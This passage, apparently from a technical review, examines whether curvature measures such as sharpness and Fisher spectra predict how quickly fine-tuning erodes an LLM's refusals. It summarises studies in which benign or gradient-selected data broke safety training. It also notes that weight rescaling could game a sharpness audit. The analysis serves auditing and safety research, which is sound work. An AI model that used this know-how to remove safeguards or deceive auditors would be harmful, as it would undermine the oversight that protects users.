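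On this account, a model that always refuses in the same way should lose its refusals faster than one with varied refusals. Experiments by Huang and colleagues with more and less diverse data were consistent with this prediction. Uniform refusals are therefore a possible cause of brittleness that sharpness may not reveal. The theory assumes that the relative pattern of interactions in the kernel stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. It also holds only to first order in the learning rate, so it does not cover bends in the fine-tuning path.

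### Which quantities to monitor

These theories disagree about the mechanism, but in all of them damage depends on the direction of fine-tuning as well as on the model. A spectrum of the safety loss describes only the model. It also leaves out how far the parameters move, and Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that limiting the largest eigenvalue does not limit forgetting if that distance can be arbitrarily large. Distance is not enough on its own either, since *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports a "drift paradox", in which updates of comparable length lead to very different losses of general ability.

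The basic quantity is therefore the curvature of the safety loss in the direction of an actual or likely update. To measure initial overlap, the auditor can compute gᵀFg, where g is the gradient on a sample of fine-tuning data, and multiply it by ½t² to predict the early damage. Checking individual examples as well as their sum would reveal gradients that initially cancel out.

Springer and colleagues call the computation needed for the coupling prohibitive, but Hg is a single Hessian-vector product. The curvature of the safety loss along Hg, (Hg)ᵀF(Hg), is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities of the model's own answers change in that direction. Two forward passes per answer are enough to estimate it. If safety has low rank, leaving out the projection P makes little difference. With a carefully chosen step size, the coupling for a particular data set is therefore much easier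 to measure than a full spectrum.

The auditor should use the direction of the customer's optimiser step rather than the gradient. Adam's first step changes every parameter by about the same amount, however small its slope. If the slope is 1 along x and 0.001 along y, plain gradient descent moves almost entirely along x, but Adam's first step is at about 45 degrees to both axes. So even when the gradient is nearly orthogonal to the sharp direction, Adam's update can have a large component along it.

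An auditor who doesn't have the customer's data can repeat these measurements on several typical data sets. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes the same difficulty for developers who want to reduce curvature before they know the later task. It adds that low curvature guarantees nothing when updates are too large for the quadratic approximation to hold.

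Even a perfect measurement of F, g and H at the released model would not detect the turn in a curved valley. To detect it, the auditor has to measure the safety loss or its curvature again at points along the fine-tuning path. The auditor has to fine-tune a copy of the model, at least briefly, to reach those points, and could then simply test whether the copy still refuses.

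## How the choice of parameters changes measured curvature

Measured curvature depends on the scale of the network's weights at every point along a fine-tuning path. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ 50-fold in sharpness. This dependence is a serious flaw if sharpness is used to predict generalisation, but only partly a flaw if it is used to predict durability, because the effect of further training also depends on the scale of the weights.

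### The same function with a different Hessian

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised the objection for networks built from rectified linear units in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Such a unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next layer by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

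The simplest version has two weights, an output of w₁w₂, a target of 1 and a loss of ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Where the output equals the target, the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The sharpness, which is the larger eigenvalue, is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although the output is 1 at both points.

Rescaling changes the Hessian from H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/10 for each weight that grew tenfold and 10 for each weight that shrank tenfold. The Fisher matrix changes in the same way. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can push the largest eigenvalue above any limit, at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. Recording the whole spectrum doesn't help much, because in a network with several hidden layers, rescaling can do the same to all but n of the non-zero eigenvalues, where n is the number of weights in the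 smallest layer.

Most current language models don't use plain rectified linear units, but their weights can be rescaled in a similar way. In the gated feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen models, for example, one weight matrix acts only as a multiplier, so doubling it and halving the matrix that follows leaves the model's answers unchanged.

### The dispute over generalisation

Dinh and colleagues argued against the popular idea that networks in flat minima generalise better, meaning that their performance drops less between training data and new data. The intuition behind that idea is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, which raises the loss only a little in a flat minimum. But rescaling a network can make it sharper without changing how well it does on new data. So for any network that generalises well, there is an equivalent one that is sharper than any given network that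 generalises badly.

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) argues, however, that ordinary training may never produce such lopsided weights. It cites a 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues of more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation, in which sharpness measures performed best.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested whether lower sharpness accompanies better generalisation when only ordinary training settings change. They trained VGG11 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100 images, raising the learning rate lowered sharpness and improved test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, it still lowered sharpness, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains for low loss at the worst nearby parameters,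 showed a similar pattern, and with large batches it could even reduce test accuracy. In a smaller network, heavy dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the solutions flatter but less accurate. So lower sharpness can occur without better test accuracy even when parameters aren't artificially rescaled, at least in small image classifiers.

### Scale-adjusted sharpness

Another response to the objection is to correct for the scale of the weights. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss when each weight may move only in proportion to its own size. For small movements around a minimum, this amounts to multiplying the Hessian entry in row i and column j by |wᵢ||wⱼ| and taking the largest eigenvalue. In the two-weight example, every entry of the adjusted Hessian is 1 at both points, so its largest eigenvalue, the scale-adjusted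 sharpness, is 2 at both.

With the correction, sharpness tracked the gap between training and test performance more closely in tests on image classifiers trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout. The rank correlation with that gap, where 1 means identical order, was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adjusted sharpness.

The correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error did not hold in larger models. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured adaptive sharpness in 56 vision transformers whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and found that the correlation was close to zero or negative. They also examined 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. On one set of unusual test sentences,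 the copies' error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness was at most 0.04.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' results for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, are more relevant to durability. Among 72 versions (the base model and 71 fine-tunes), the flatter ones did worse on unusual images. They suggest that high learning rates, which tended to give flat solutions, destroyed useful features from pretraining. Choosing the flattest version would have tended to select one that had lost more of the base model's robustness. These results are a reason for caution when measuring flatness after fine-tuning, but they don't show whether a model that is flat before fine-tuning is durable.

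Adjusting each weight separately also doesn't account for some ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its output. In the basic form of attention, a score depends on the query weights q and the key weights k only through their product. Suppose the score is q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and its target is 1. The weights q = k = (1, 0) and q = k = (0.71, 0.71) both give a score of 1. Ordinary sharpness is 2 at both points, but scale-adjusted sharpness falls from 2 at the first to 1 at the second.

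Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) remove this ambiguity in *Hide & Seek* by treating all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point. They measure how much the loss rises along curved paths between different functions. In large vision transformers and language models, this measure correlated with generalisation more strongly than any earlier one they knew of. Some failures to link curvature to generalisation in transformers may therefore come from how curvature was measured, not from the idea that the two are related.

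In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that even sharpness measures designed to ignore layer-wise rescaling often give higher values for better networks. Image classifiers trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM were often sharper than those trained without them, yet they generalised better, withstood corrupted images better and had better-calibrated confidence. In a separate test on synthetic data, a tighter boundary between two classes increased sharpness even when the network classified new points perfectly.

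A sharp safety loss, like an outlier, may reflect a useful distinction. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison but explains how to treat poisoning may have a sharper loss than one that refuses all questions about poisons.

### Moving to a new target

Generalisation depends only on the function a network computes, so any predictor of generalisation should give the same score to two networks that compute the same function. The durability of safety training also depends on how further training changes the weights.

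Suppose the two-weight network has learned the target 1, and a customer then trains it towards a target of 2 with a learning rate of 0.001. The new loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 2)², and the first step of gradient descent adds 0.001 × w₂ to w₁ and 0.001 × w₁ to w₂. From (1, 1), this step leads to (1.001, 1.001) and raises the output from 1 to 1.002. From (10, 0.1), it leads to (10.0001, 0.11) and raises the output from 1 to 1.100. The sharper network's output changes about 50 times as much, which matches the ratio of the two sharpness values.

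The matrix D explains the difference. An update d to the original network has the same effect as the update D⁻¹d to the rescaled network, and adds the same amount to the loss. But rescaling changes the gradient from g to Dg, so gradient descent with learning rate η makes the update −ηDg instead of −ηD⁻¹g, which would match the original update −ηg. It therefore takes larger steps along the weights that shrank, where each unit of movement now has a larger effect on the output.

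Dependence on the parametrisation is partly an advantage when measuring durability under gradient descent. A measure that ignores rescaling gives both networks the same value, even though their responses to training differ 50-fold. The objection of Dinh and colleagues still applies to sharpness as a description of the function, but an auditor wants to know how training will change the function.

In this example, sharpness predicts how fast the output changes but not its final value. The network at (1, 1) needs about 50 steps to reach an output of 1.1, but both networks eventually reach 2 with enough training. A customer could also raise the learning rate 50-fold at (1, 1) and get almost the same first change in output as in the other network. If the customer's own task depends on the same weights, rescaling also speeds up learning on that task. A customer who stops as soon as the model has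 learned the task might then do no more damage than without rescaling.

Training can end at different solutions when many fit the new data. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied a network made of 100 products like w₁w₂. It had features from pretraining, only some of which the new task needed. They trained it until the loss on the new task was nearly zero. Runs with large learning rates lost many of the unneeded features, while runs with small ones kept more. Runs that spent more time in sharp regions also forgot more. Sharpness can therefore be related to lasting damage as well as speed, although this network is far simpler than a chat model.

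### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

The factor of 50 holds only for plain gradient descent, because Adam's first step moves all weights by about the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.001, the output of the network at (1, 1) again rises to 1.002. The network at (10, 0.1) moves to (10.001, 0.101), and its output rises to 1.010, which is only about 5 times as large a change. If an optimiser instead changed each weight by the same percentage, both outputs would change equally, and scale-adjusted sharpness would be the right measure.

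Preconditioned sharpness accounts for the optimiser. It is the largest eigenvalue of P^−½HP^−½, where H is the Hessian and P is the diagonal matrix of the gradient sizes by which Adam divides its steps. On the first step, ignoring momentum, these divisors are the absolute values of the gradient's components, which are 1 and 1 at (1, 1) but 0.1 and 10 at (10, 0.1). For the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, the preconditioned sharpness is 2 at the first point and 10.1 at the second, which matches the fivefold difference in response.

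The divisors depend on the data as well as the optimiser. If the new target were 1.1 instead of 2, all the gradients would be ten times smaller, and the two values would be 20 and 101. An auditor could use the optimiser state from the developer's training, but customers normally start with a fresh state that reflects their own data. Preconditioned sharpness therefore depends on more than the released weights.

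Ordinary sharpness can be especially misleading for models trained with Adam. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier with Adam, using the full data set at every step. The preconditioned sharpness levelled off near 38/η, Adam's stability limit with its usual momentum setting, while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. When Adam became unstable, the gradients grew, and so did the divisors Adam applies to its updates, which allowed training to continue into regions of higher curvature.

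Adam's settings also affected the sharpness of the finished network. At large batch sizes, Cohen and colleagues got sharper solutions when they lowered the learning rate or let the divisors adapt faster. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a VGG network trained with an adaptive optimiser was 40 times as sharp as one trained with stochastic gradient descent. The sharper network may well respond more strongly to fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, but its response to Adam can't be inferred from the figure of 40.

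Customers who use LoRA also choose new parameters. In the simplest case, LoRA adds a product ba to a weight, with b starting at zero. The first step of gradient descent changes b in proportion to a, so it changes the combined weight in proportion to a². Doubling the starting value of a makes this first change four times as large under gradient descent and twice as large under Adam. Curvature measured in the original weights doesn't include this factor.

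A developer who has to meet a limit on ordinary sharpness could also do so by rescaling the weights. Moving them from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) cuts the sharpness 50-fold without changing any of the network's answers. For a customer who uses Adam, the network's initial response to fine-tuning would shrink only fivefold, and anyone with access to the weights could reverse the rescaling first. An auditor could detect this trick with scale-adjusted sharpness, which the rescaling wouldn't change, but would then miss the part of the improvement that is real.

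### Why thresholds don't carry over between architectures

Suppose another network sums 100 products of the form uv, with all 200 weights equal to 0.1. Its output is also 1, and its ordinary sharpness is also 2. The table compares the three networks after one step towards a target of 2, with a learning rate of 0.001.

| Network | Ordinary sharpness | Scale-adjusted sharpness | Change in output, gradient descent | Change in output, Adam |
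|---|---|---|---|---|
| One product, weights 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| One product, weights 10 and 0.1 | 100.01 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 100 products, all weights 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

With Adam, the wide network changes ten times as much as the narrow one with weights of 1, although both have an ordinary sharpness of 2. This is because Adam moves all 200 weights by the full learning rate, and their effects add up. Scale-adjusted sharpness ranks the two networks in the wrong order, since it is 100 times lower for the wide one. A sharpness limit that worked for one width could therefore be far too loose for another, even if every customer used the same optimiser and learning rate.

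Normalisation layers cause a similar problem. When such a layer directly follows a set of weights, doubling those weights does not change the output but cuts their curvature to a quarter. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, would then raise the measured curvature without changing the function. Architectures that place their normalisation layers differently will also differ in which weights can be rescaled without changing the output.

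Research on generalisation offers no common scale for comparing curvature between models. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only models with the same architecture, measured on the same data, because changing either one changes the loss surface. They also note that adaptive sharpness falls as a classifier becomes more confident, so they repeated their measurements with the output scores rescaled to a standard size. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared sharpness across architectures and data sets and found no clear best range.

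An auditor who wants a sharpness threshold would have to calibrate it for each architecture by fine-tuning several such models and recording the sharpness above which they stop refusing. The threshold would hold only for the optimiser, learning rate and form of fine-tuning used in those tests, and a customer could choose others.

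## Curvature measured in safety-trained models

Versions of a single model share an architecture, so comparing them avoids most of these problems of scale. Three research groups have done this for safety behaviour, and their results seem to conflict. Springer and colleagues link brittle safety to sharp directions. Guo and colleagues found that safety training left a model about a hundred times flatter, yet 100 harmless examples still broke its refusals. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning hardly changes the loss landscape for harmful content, even when the model starts to answer harmful requests.

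### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves a model along the directions that matter for safe answers. They used Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B and treated each weight matrix separately. For each matrix, they built a projected empirical Fisher matrix F from 100 safe answers, with each gradient shortened to 4,096 numbers. After fine-tuning, they applied the same projection to the change in the weights and computed

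Overlap Score = (RΔW)ᵀ F (RΔW)

Here R is the random projection and ΔW is the weight changes flattened into a vector. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the second-order estimate of the damage, applied to one weight matrix at a time.

Both models were fine-tuned on seven data sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded their replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

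| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
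| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the two sets of bad advice had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data. The first three data sets, which Springer and colleagues class as benign, had much lower scores.

The exception was the selected Alpaca examples, which earlier researchers had picked by matching gradients to weaken safety. On Llama, these examples raised the harmfulness grade to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, but the Overlap Score did not clearly separate them from the benign sets. This comparison matters most for an audit because both Alpaca sets consist of ordinary instructions and answers, whereas anyone who reads the training data can spot bad medical advice. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the projection or the variety of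 topics in Alpaca might explain why the score failed to separate them.

The maths problems raise a similar doubt. They belong to the low-scoring group, but they increased Qwen's grade to 3.42, not far below the 3.68 for the selected Alpaca examples. On Qwen, the score therefore seems to distinguish between kinds of data better than between outcomes.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness, even though the grades for Llama ranged from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also suggest that predicting LoRA's damage requires measuring curvature coupling, the bend in the fine-tuning path. The second explanation is doubtful because the finished weight change already includes the effect of any bend.

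Part of the success with full fine-tuning could also come from the length of the update. Doubling ΔW quadruples the score, and data that differ more from a model's usual answers may cause larger updates. The projection adds to this problem. In a weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, two unrelated directions have an average squared cosine of about one in 4.2 million. After projection to 4,096 numbers, the average is about one in 4,096, roughly a thousand times higher. An update with no real overlap would therefore still get a nonzero score, which would grow with the update's squared length. Springer and colleagues don't report how well squared length alone separates the data sets.

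### Prediction in advance

The overlap can be computed only after fine-tuning, because it depends on ΔW, the difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues nevertheless describe it as quantifiable "before observing safety failures" and say that their method needs only the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix. Once the fine-tuning is finished, one can test the model's safety directly with harmful requests. The fine-tuning is also short, since full fine-tuning on 100 examples takes 25 steps with their settings.

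The score is predictive in a weaker sense, because it doesn't use the model's replies to harmful requests. It might therefore flag a fine-tuned model when the available safety test leaves out some kind of harm. But this check happens after fine-tuning, so it can't provide a warning when the original model is released.

To make a real forecast, the auditor would have to replace ΔW with the gradient on the customer's data, or with the update after the first few steps, and then test whether the score predicts later harmfulness. Springer and colleagues did not run this test. Their experiment also doesn't show that the path bent towards the sharp directions, as their Alignment Instability Condition requires, because an update that pointed along those directions from the start would also score high.

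### Flatter but still brittle

Guo and colleagues measured sharpness in the standard Llama-3.1-8B, again after extra safety training, and again after further fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. They used 100 harmful requests with refusals as the target answers and estimated a separate empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in each layer. As a control, they did the same with 100 questions from the science dataset SciQ and a version of the model trained to answer them.

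In the standard model, the safety curvature was more concentrated than the science curvature. The largest eigenvalue made up 0.491 of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 0.271 for science. The gap was much wider in the second-to-last layer, with 0.718 for safety and 0.223 for science. The number of eigenvalues that stand out from the average differed less, with 8 for safety and 11 for science.

Safety training then lowered the largest safety eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After the 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became even flatter, but sharpness in the last layer's down-projection (the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's result back into the model's internal state) rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

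These measurements appear to come from the version with about 10,000 safety examples. Guo and colleagues report no spectrum for the 256-example version, which had the highest attack success rate, 85.7%.

An alarm set at half the standard model's sharpness would have flagged the standard model but passed the safety-trained one, whose sharpness was about one-fiftieth of that threshold. Yet after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, attack success rates were 75.4% for the standard model and 59.6% for the safety-trained one, both far too high for release. With LoRA, the safety-trained model did worse than the standard one.

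If damage followed ½ dᵀFd and both models moved equally far in the same directions, a hundredfold fall in F should have cut the damage a hundredfold. Three things could explain why refusals collapsed anyway. The update may have gone about ten times as far along the sharp directions, the curvature may have risen during fine-tuning, or the measured fall may not reflect a real fall in curvature. Guo and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing the rise in the last layer. If they are right, auditors can't predict the collapse from sharpness at release, because the dangerous curvature appears only afterwards.

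This conflicts with the idea that high sharpness means brittle safety, but less directly with the experiments of Springer and colleagues. They compared data sets on the same model and never tested whether sharper models are less durable. Guo and colleagues also found that the data matter. When they fine-tuned the 256-example version on 100 random Alpaca examples, its attack success rate rose to 83.0%. With the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, it rose to 54.2% under one selection method and 61.8% under another. The starting model, and so its sharpness, was the same each time. (The selection didn't always help. On the 10,000-example version, the second method gave 70.6%, compared with 63.4% for random examples.)

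### How confidence lowers the empirical Fisher

The hundredfold fall could come largely from the choice of estimator. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) derive the problem for the last layer of a classifier. For the weights wₖ that produce the score zₖ of class k, the empirical Fisher value is the average of

(pₖ − yₖ)² × (∂zₖ/∂wₖ)²

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the classifier is nearly certain of the right answer, the first factor is close to zero for every class, however strongly the weights affect the scores. A language model that assigns high probability to a fixed refusal has the same problem at every token.

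In the earlier example with log-odds of a + b plus a constant, raising the probability of refusal from 90% to 99% lowers the empirical value a hundredfold and the true Fisher value ninefold. An 11.2-fold rise in the empirical value requires only a drop from 99% to 96.7%, which raises the true value about threefold. Refusals have many tokens, so the example shows only that modest changes in confidence can cause large changes in measured sharpness.

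Guo and colleagues' choice of data makes the problem worse. They drew the 100 requests from the safety-training set, which the model had already been trained on five times, and GPT-4o had written the refusals. The standard model already refused 94% of harmful requests in the behavioural test, but it could do so in its own words and still give GPT-4o's wording a low probability. Training on that wording would lower the measured sharpness even if it barely changed how often the model refused.

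Using the true Fisher matrix would remove the dependence on GPT-4o's wording, but not the effect of confidence. As a model grows more confident, its measured sharpness falls much more than its safety margin widens, so it can be both flat and brittle even with no hidden sharp direction.

Lower confidence in refusals doesn't alone explain everything that Guo and colleagues saw. If it had scaled all the gradients equally, sharpness would have risen in every layer after fine-tuning, but it fell in the middle layers. Part of the change was specific to the last layers. That part could be a real change in curvature, or a change in which tokens the model gets wrong, since errors on different tokens send different gradients back through the network.

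Differences in code can also change the scale of curvature values. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways to compute Fisher values for a method that protects important weights during training. Popular software squares the summed gradient of a whole batch instead of squaring each example's gradient. With that shortcut, the best protection strength was orders of magnitude larger than with the exact calculation. An auditor who compares sharpness values from two laboratories needs to know which calculation each used.

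### How 100 gradients can look low-rank

Springer and colleagues also use their Fisher matrices as evidence that safety depends on few directions. They prove that if a layer's activations and error signals lie in a space of r dimensions, its empirical Fisher matrix has a rank of at most r times the layer's width. For r = 10 and a width of 2,048, that limit is 20,480. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have a rank above 100, so it would satisfy the limit even if their assumption about the activations were false.

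They point to the steep fall of the eigenvalues in every layer. The sample size alone doesn't guarantee this fall, but unequal gradient lengths could still cause it. If 100 gradients are all at right angles to one another, each eigenvalue is one hundredth of a gradient's squared length. An answer whose gradient is ten times as long as the others then produces an eigenvalue 100 times as large. The spectrum looks concentrated only because the model gave one answer a low probability.

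The comparison by Guo and colleagues is less vulnerable to error because the safety and science matrices both use 100 gradients, so the same limit applies to each. Dividing by the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues also cancels any overall effect of confidence. But refusals resemble one another far more than science answers do, so their gradients also tend to be more similar.

Suppose the 100 gradients have equal lengths and each is the sum of a part they all share and an individual part at right angles to everything else. A top share of 0.491 then means that the shared part holds 37% of the squared length, and a top share of 0.271 means that it holds 18%. Stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" might account for that difference. An experimenter could check this by pairing harmless questions with one stock reply and seeing whether their curvature becomes as concentrated. The experimenter could also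 find the sharpest directions from 50 harmful requests and measure how much of the gradients on 50 new harmful requests lies along them.

### Locating the damage inside the network

Guo and colleagues also looked for the cause of the collapse in the model's activations. They used the logit lens, which takes the internal state after each layer and passes it to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. At the position where the reply begins, they compared the highest score among a set of refusal words with the highest among a set of compliance words.

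In the safety-trained model, the scores for refusal words overtook those for compliance words in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal scores still rose through the network, but the compliance scores rose earlier and further. This suggests that the refusal signal survived fine-tuning but a stronger compliance signal outweighed it.

They then used activation patching, copying the internal state at one layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original gap between refusal and compliance. Copying in the other direction switched the safety-trained model's preference from refusal to compliance.

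Guo and colleagues conclude that the computation in the final layer controls the change. The 96.9% is weak evidence for this, because only a normalisation step and the unembedding layer come after the final layer. Copying the state there transfers nearly the whole decision, whichever layer made it. The smaller effect of patches at earlier layers is more informative, but it could also arise because the patch covers a single position in the text, and later layers still read the fine-tuned model's states at all the others. Swapping the last layer's weights between the two models would be a more direct test.

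The damage was easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the 10,000-example version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the 256-example version. The ten-example result is stronger evidence that the model still recognised harmful requests, since an apology at the start might make it refuse harmless requests too.

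### A preserved loss landscape

Bach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the loss. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written instructions and answers, and measured the loss on each of 330 harmful examples before and after. With LoRA, the correlations between the two losses were between 0.992 and 0.995. With full fine-tuning, they were 0.852 for Llama-2-7B, 0.990 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.941 for Qwen2.5-7B. On ordinary instructions from Dolly and Alpaca, the correlations ranged from −0.055 to 0.550.

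An earlier version of the paper, by Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), also listed Mistral-7B at 0.771 and Gemma 2 at 0.799. The journal version omits both, so its range of 0.85 to 0.99 makes the pattern look more uniform than it was.

The correlation can also stay high when a model becomes less safe, because it ignores a shift that affects every example equally. If the losses on three harmful answers fall from 8, 9 and 10 to 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is exactly 1, yet all three answers have become far more likely. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.4% of test requests before fine-tuning, 25.5% after LoRA (correlation 0.995) and 42.0% after full fine-tuning (correlation 0.990).

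It is unclear what the harmful loss measures. Its average for Llama-2-7B was 11.35 before fine-tuning. If that is an average per token, as the values of about 3 on ordinary data suggest, it is higher than the loss of 10.4 that a model would have if it gave all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability. Normal sentences are much more predictable than a loss of 10.4 implies, even when their content is harmful.

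Bach and colleagues then examined curvature. They moved each model's weights along two directions based on its gradients, computed the loss at 400 points on a grid with 32 examples, and estimated the Laplacian, which is the sum of the second derivatives in the two directions. Their measure of structural difference is

(1 − |correlation between the two Laplacians|) × 100%

In two plots, fine-tuning changed the landscape less for harmful content than for general data. In the first, for Llama-3-8B, the original and fine-tuned models differed by 1.46% on harmful content and 20.37% on general data. In the second, for LoRA, the differences were 12.79% and 71.98%, respectively.

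This measure can't detect the changes that matter most to an auditor. The difference would be 0% if fine-tuning made the harmful loss ten times as sharp at every point on the grid. Because the measure uses absolute values, the difference would also be 0% if every valley became a ridge of the same shape. The result is therefore compatible with the 11.2-fold rise that Guo and colleagues found. The grid also covers only two directions in a space with eight billion dimensions.

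The contrast is less dramatic in the raw losses on the same grid. After fine-tuning, the harmful loss fell by an average of 0.346, slightly more than the benign loss, which fell by 0.257. The change in the harmful loss was more even across the grid, with a standard deviation of 0.387 compared with 0.810 for the benign loss, so the shape of the harmful landscape changed less.

Using an approximate inverse Hessian and 50 harmful examples, Bach and colleagues lowered the harmful response rate of the LoRA-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 25.5% to 3.0%, and that of the fully fine-tuned version from 42.0% to 10.5%. This is the strongest evidence that safety can still be recovered after fine-tuning, but a model whose safety is easy to restore may be just as easy to break again.

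### Flat in most directions and steep in a few

Specifying the direction in which the weights move resolves much of the conflict. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's refusals and other abilities change when its weights move in random directions, in the worst direction they could find, and in the direction of actual fine-tuning.

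Random changes to the weights had almost no effect on safety within a wide region. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged when the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Yet Guo and colleagues raised the same model's attack success rate from 7.3% to 63.6% by fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples, which changed the weights far less. They took 25 steps with a learning rate of 0.00005, so if they used Adam, no weight could have moved much more than 0.001.

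In the worst direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance that Chen and colleagues plotted, so their experiment shows that a sharp drop exists but not how close it is. Fine-tuning on Alpaca had a narrower safe region than random movement but a wider one than the worst direction. Fine-tuning on harmful data quickly destroyed safety but left the other abilities intact.

*AsFT* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry in Llama-2-7B. The model stayed safe over a long distance along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions, but only over a short distance in the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

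An average over random directions is therefore a poor guide to durability. Chen and colleagues found that the safe region of Llama and Qwen was as wide as the region in which their basic language abilities survive. Yet fine-tuning damaged safety far more than general knowledge in the Qwen experiment by Guo and colleagues, where attack success rose by 56 points and the general-knowledge score fell by less than 5. The restored model of Bach and colleagues scored 56.1 on a test of safety under random perturbations, compared with 21.1 for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, but its safety may not survive further fine-tuning, which they did not test.

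### Which comparisons survive

| Comparison | Effect of confidence | Effect of using few gradients | What an auditor can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness before and after safety training | Could produce most of the hundredfold fall | Small, since both samples have 100 gradients | Nothing about durability |
| Last-layer sharpness before and after fine-tuning | Could produce the 11.2-fold rise | Small | A sign of damage that a refusal test also detects |
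| Last layer against middle layers | Partly cancels | Small | A clue to where the model changed |
| Concentration of safety and science curvature | Mostly cancels | Same limit for both | A real difference, perhaps due to uniform refusals |
| Overlap Scores of data sets on one model | Cancels, because F is the same | Could miss important directions | A ranking after full fine-tuning, if update length doesn't explain it |
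| Loss landscapes before and after fine-tuning | Correlations ignore uniform changes in scale | Covers only two directions | Similar shape, but not similar safety |

The most reliable comparisons use one Fisher matrix for several updates, or one checkpoint for several kinds of data. A release alarm would instead have to compare different models before customers fine-tune them. Guo and colleagues come closest, but their sharpness results cover only two starting models, and how the models rank in durability depends on the kind of fine-tuning. None of the three groups ranked a larger set of safety-trained models by sharpness and then checked whether the sharper ones lost their refusals sooner.

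## Experiments on curvature and forgetting

Research on forgetting comes closer to such a test. In these experiments, researchers train a model, train it further on other data, and track how much of the earlier learning it retains. Several groups measured curvature, or a closely related quantity, before the further training. But most studied general abilities rather than refusals, often in very small models.

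### Reversal in a 70-million-parameter model

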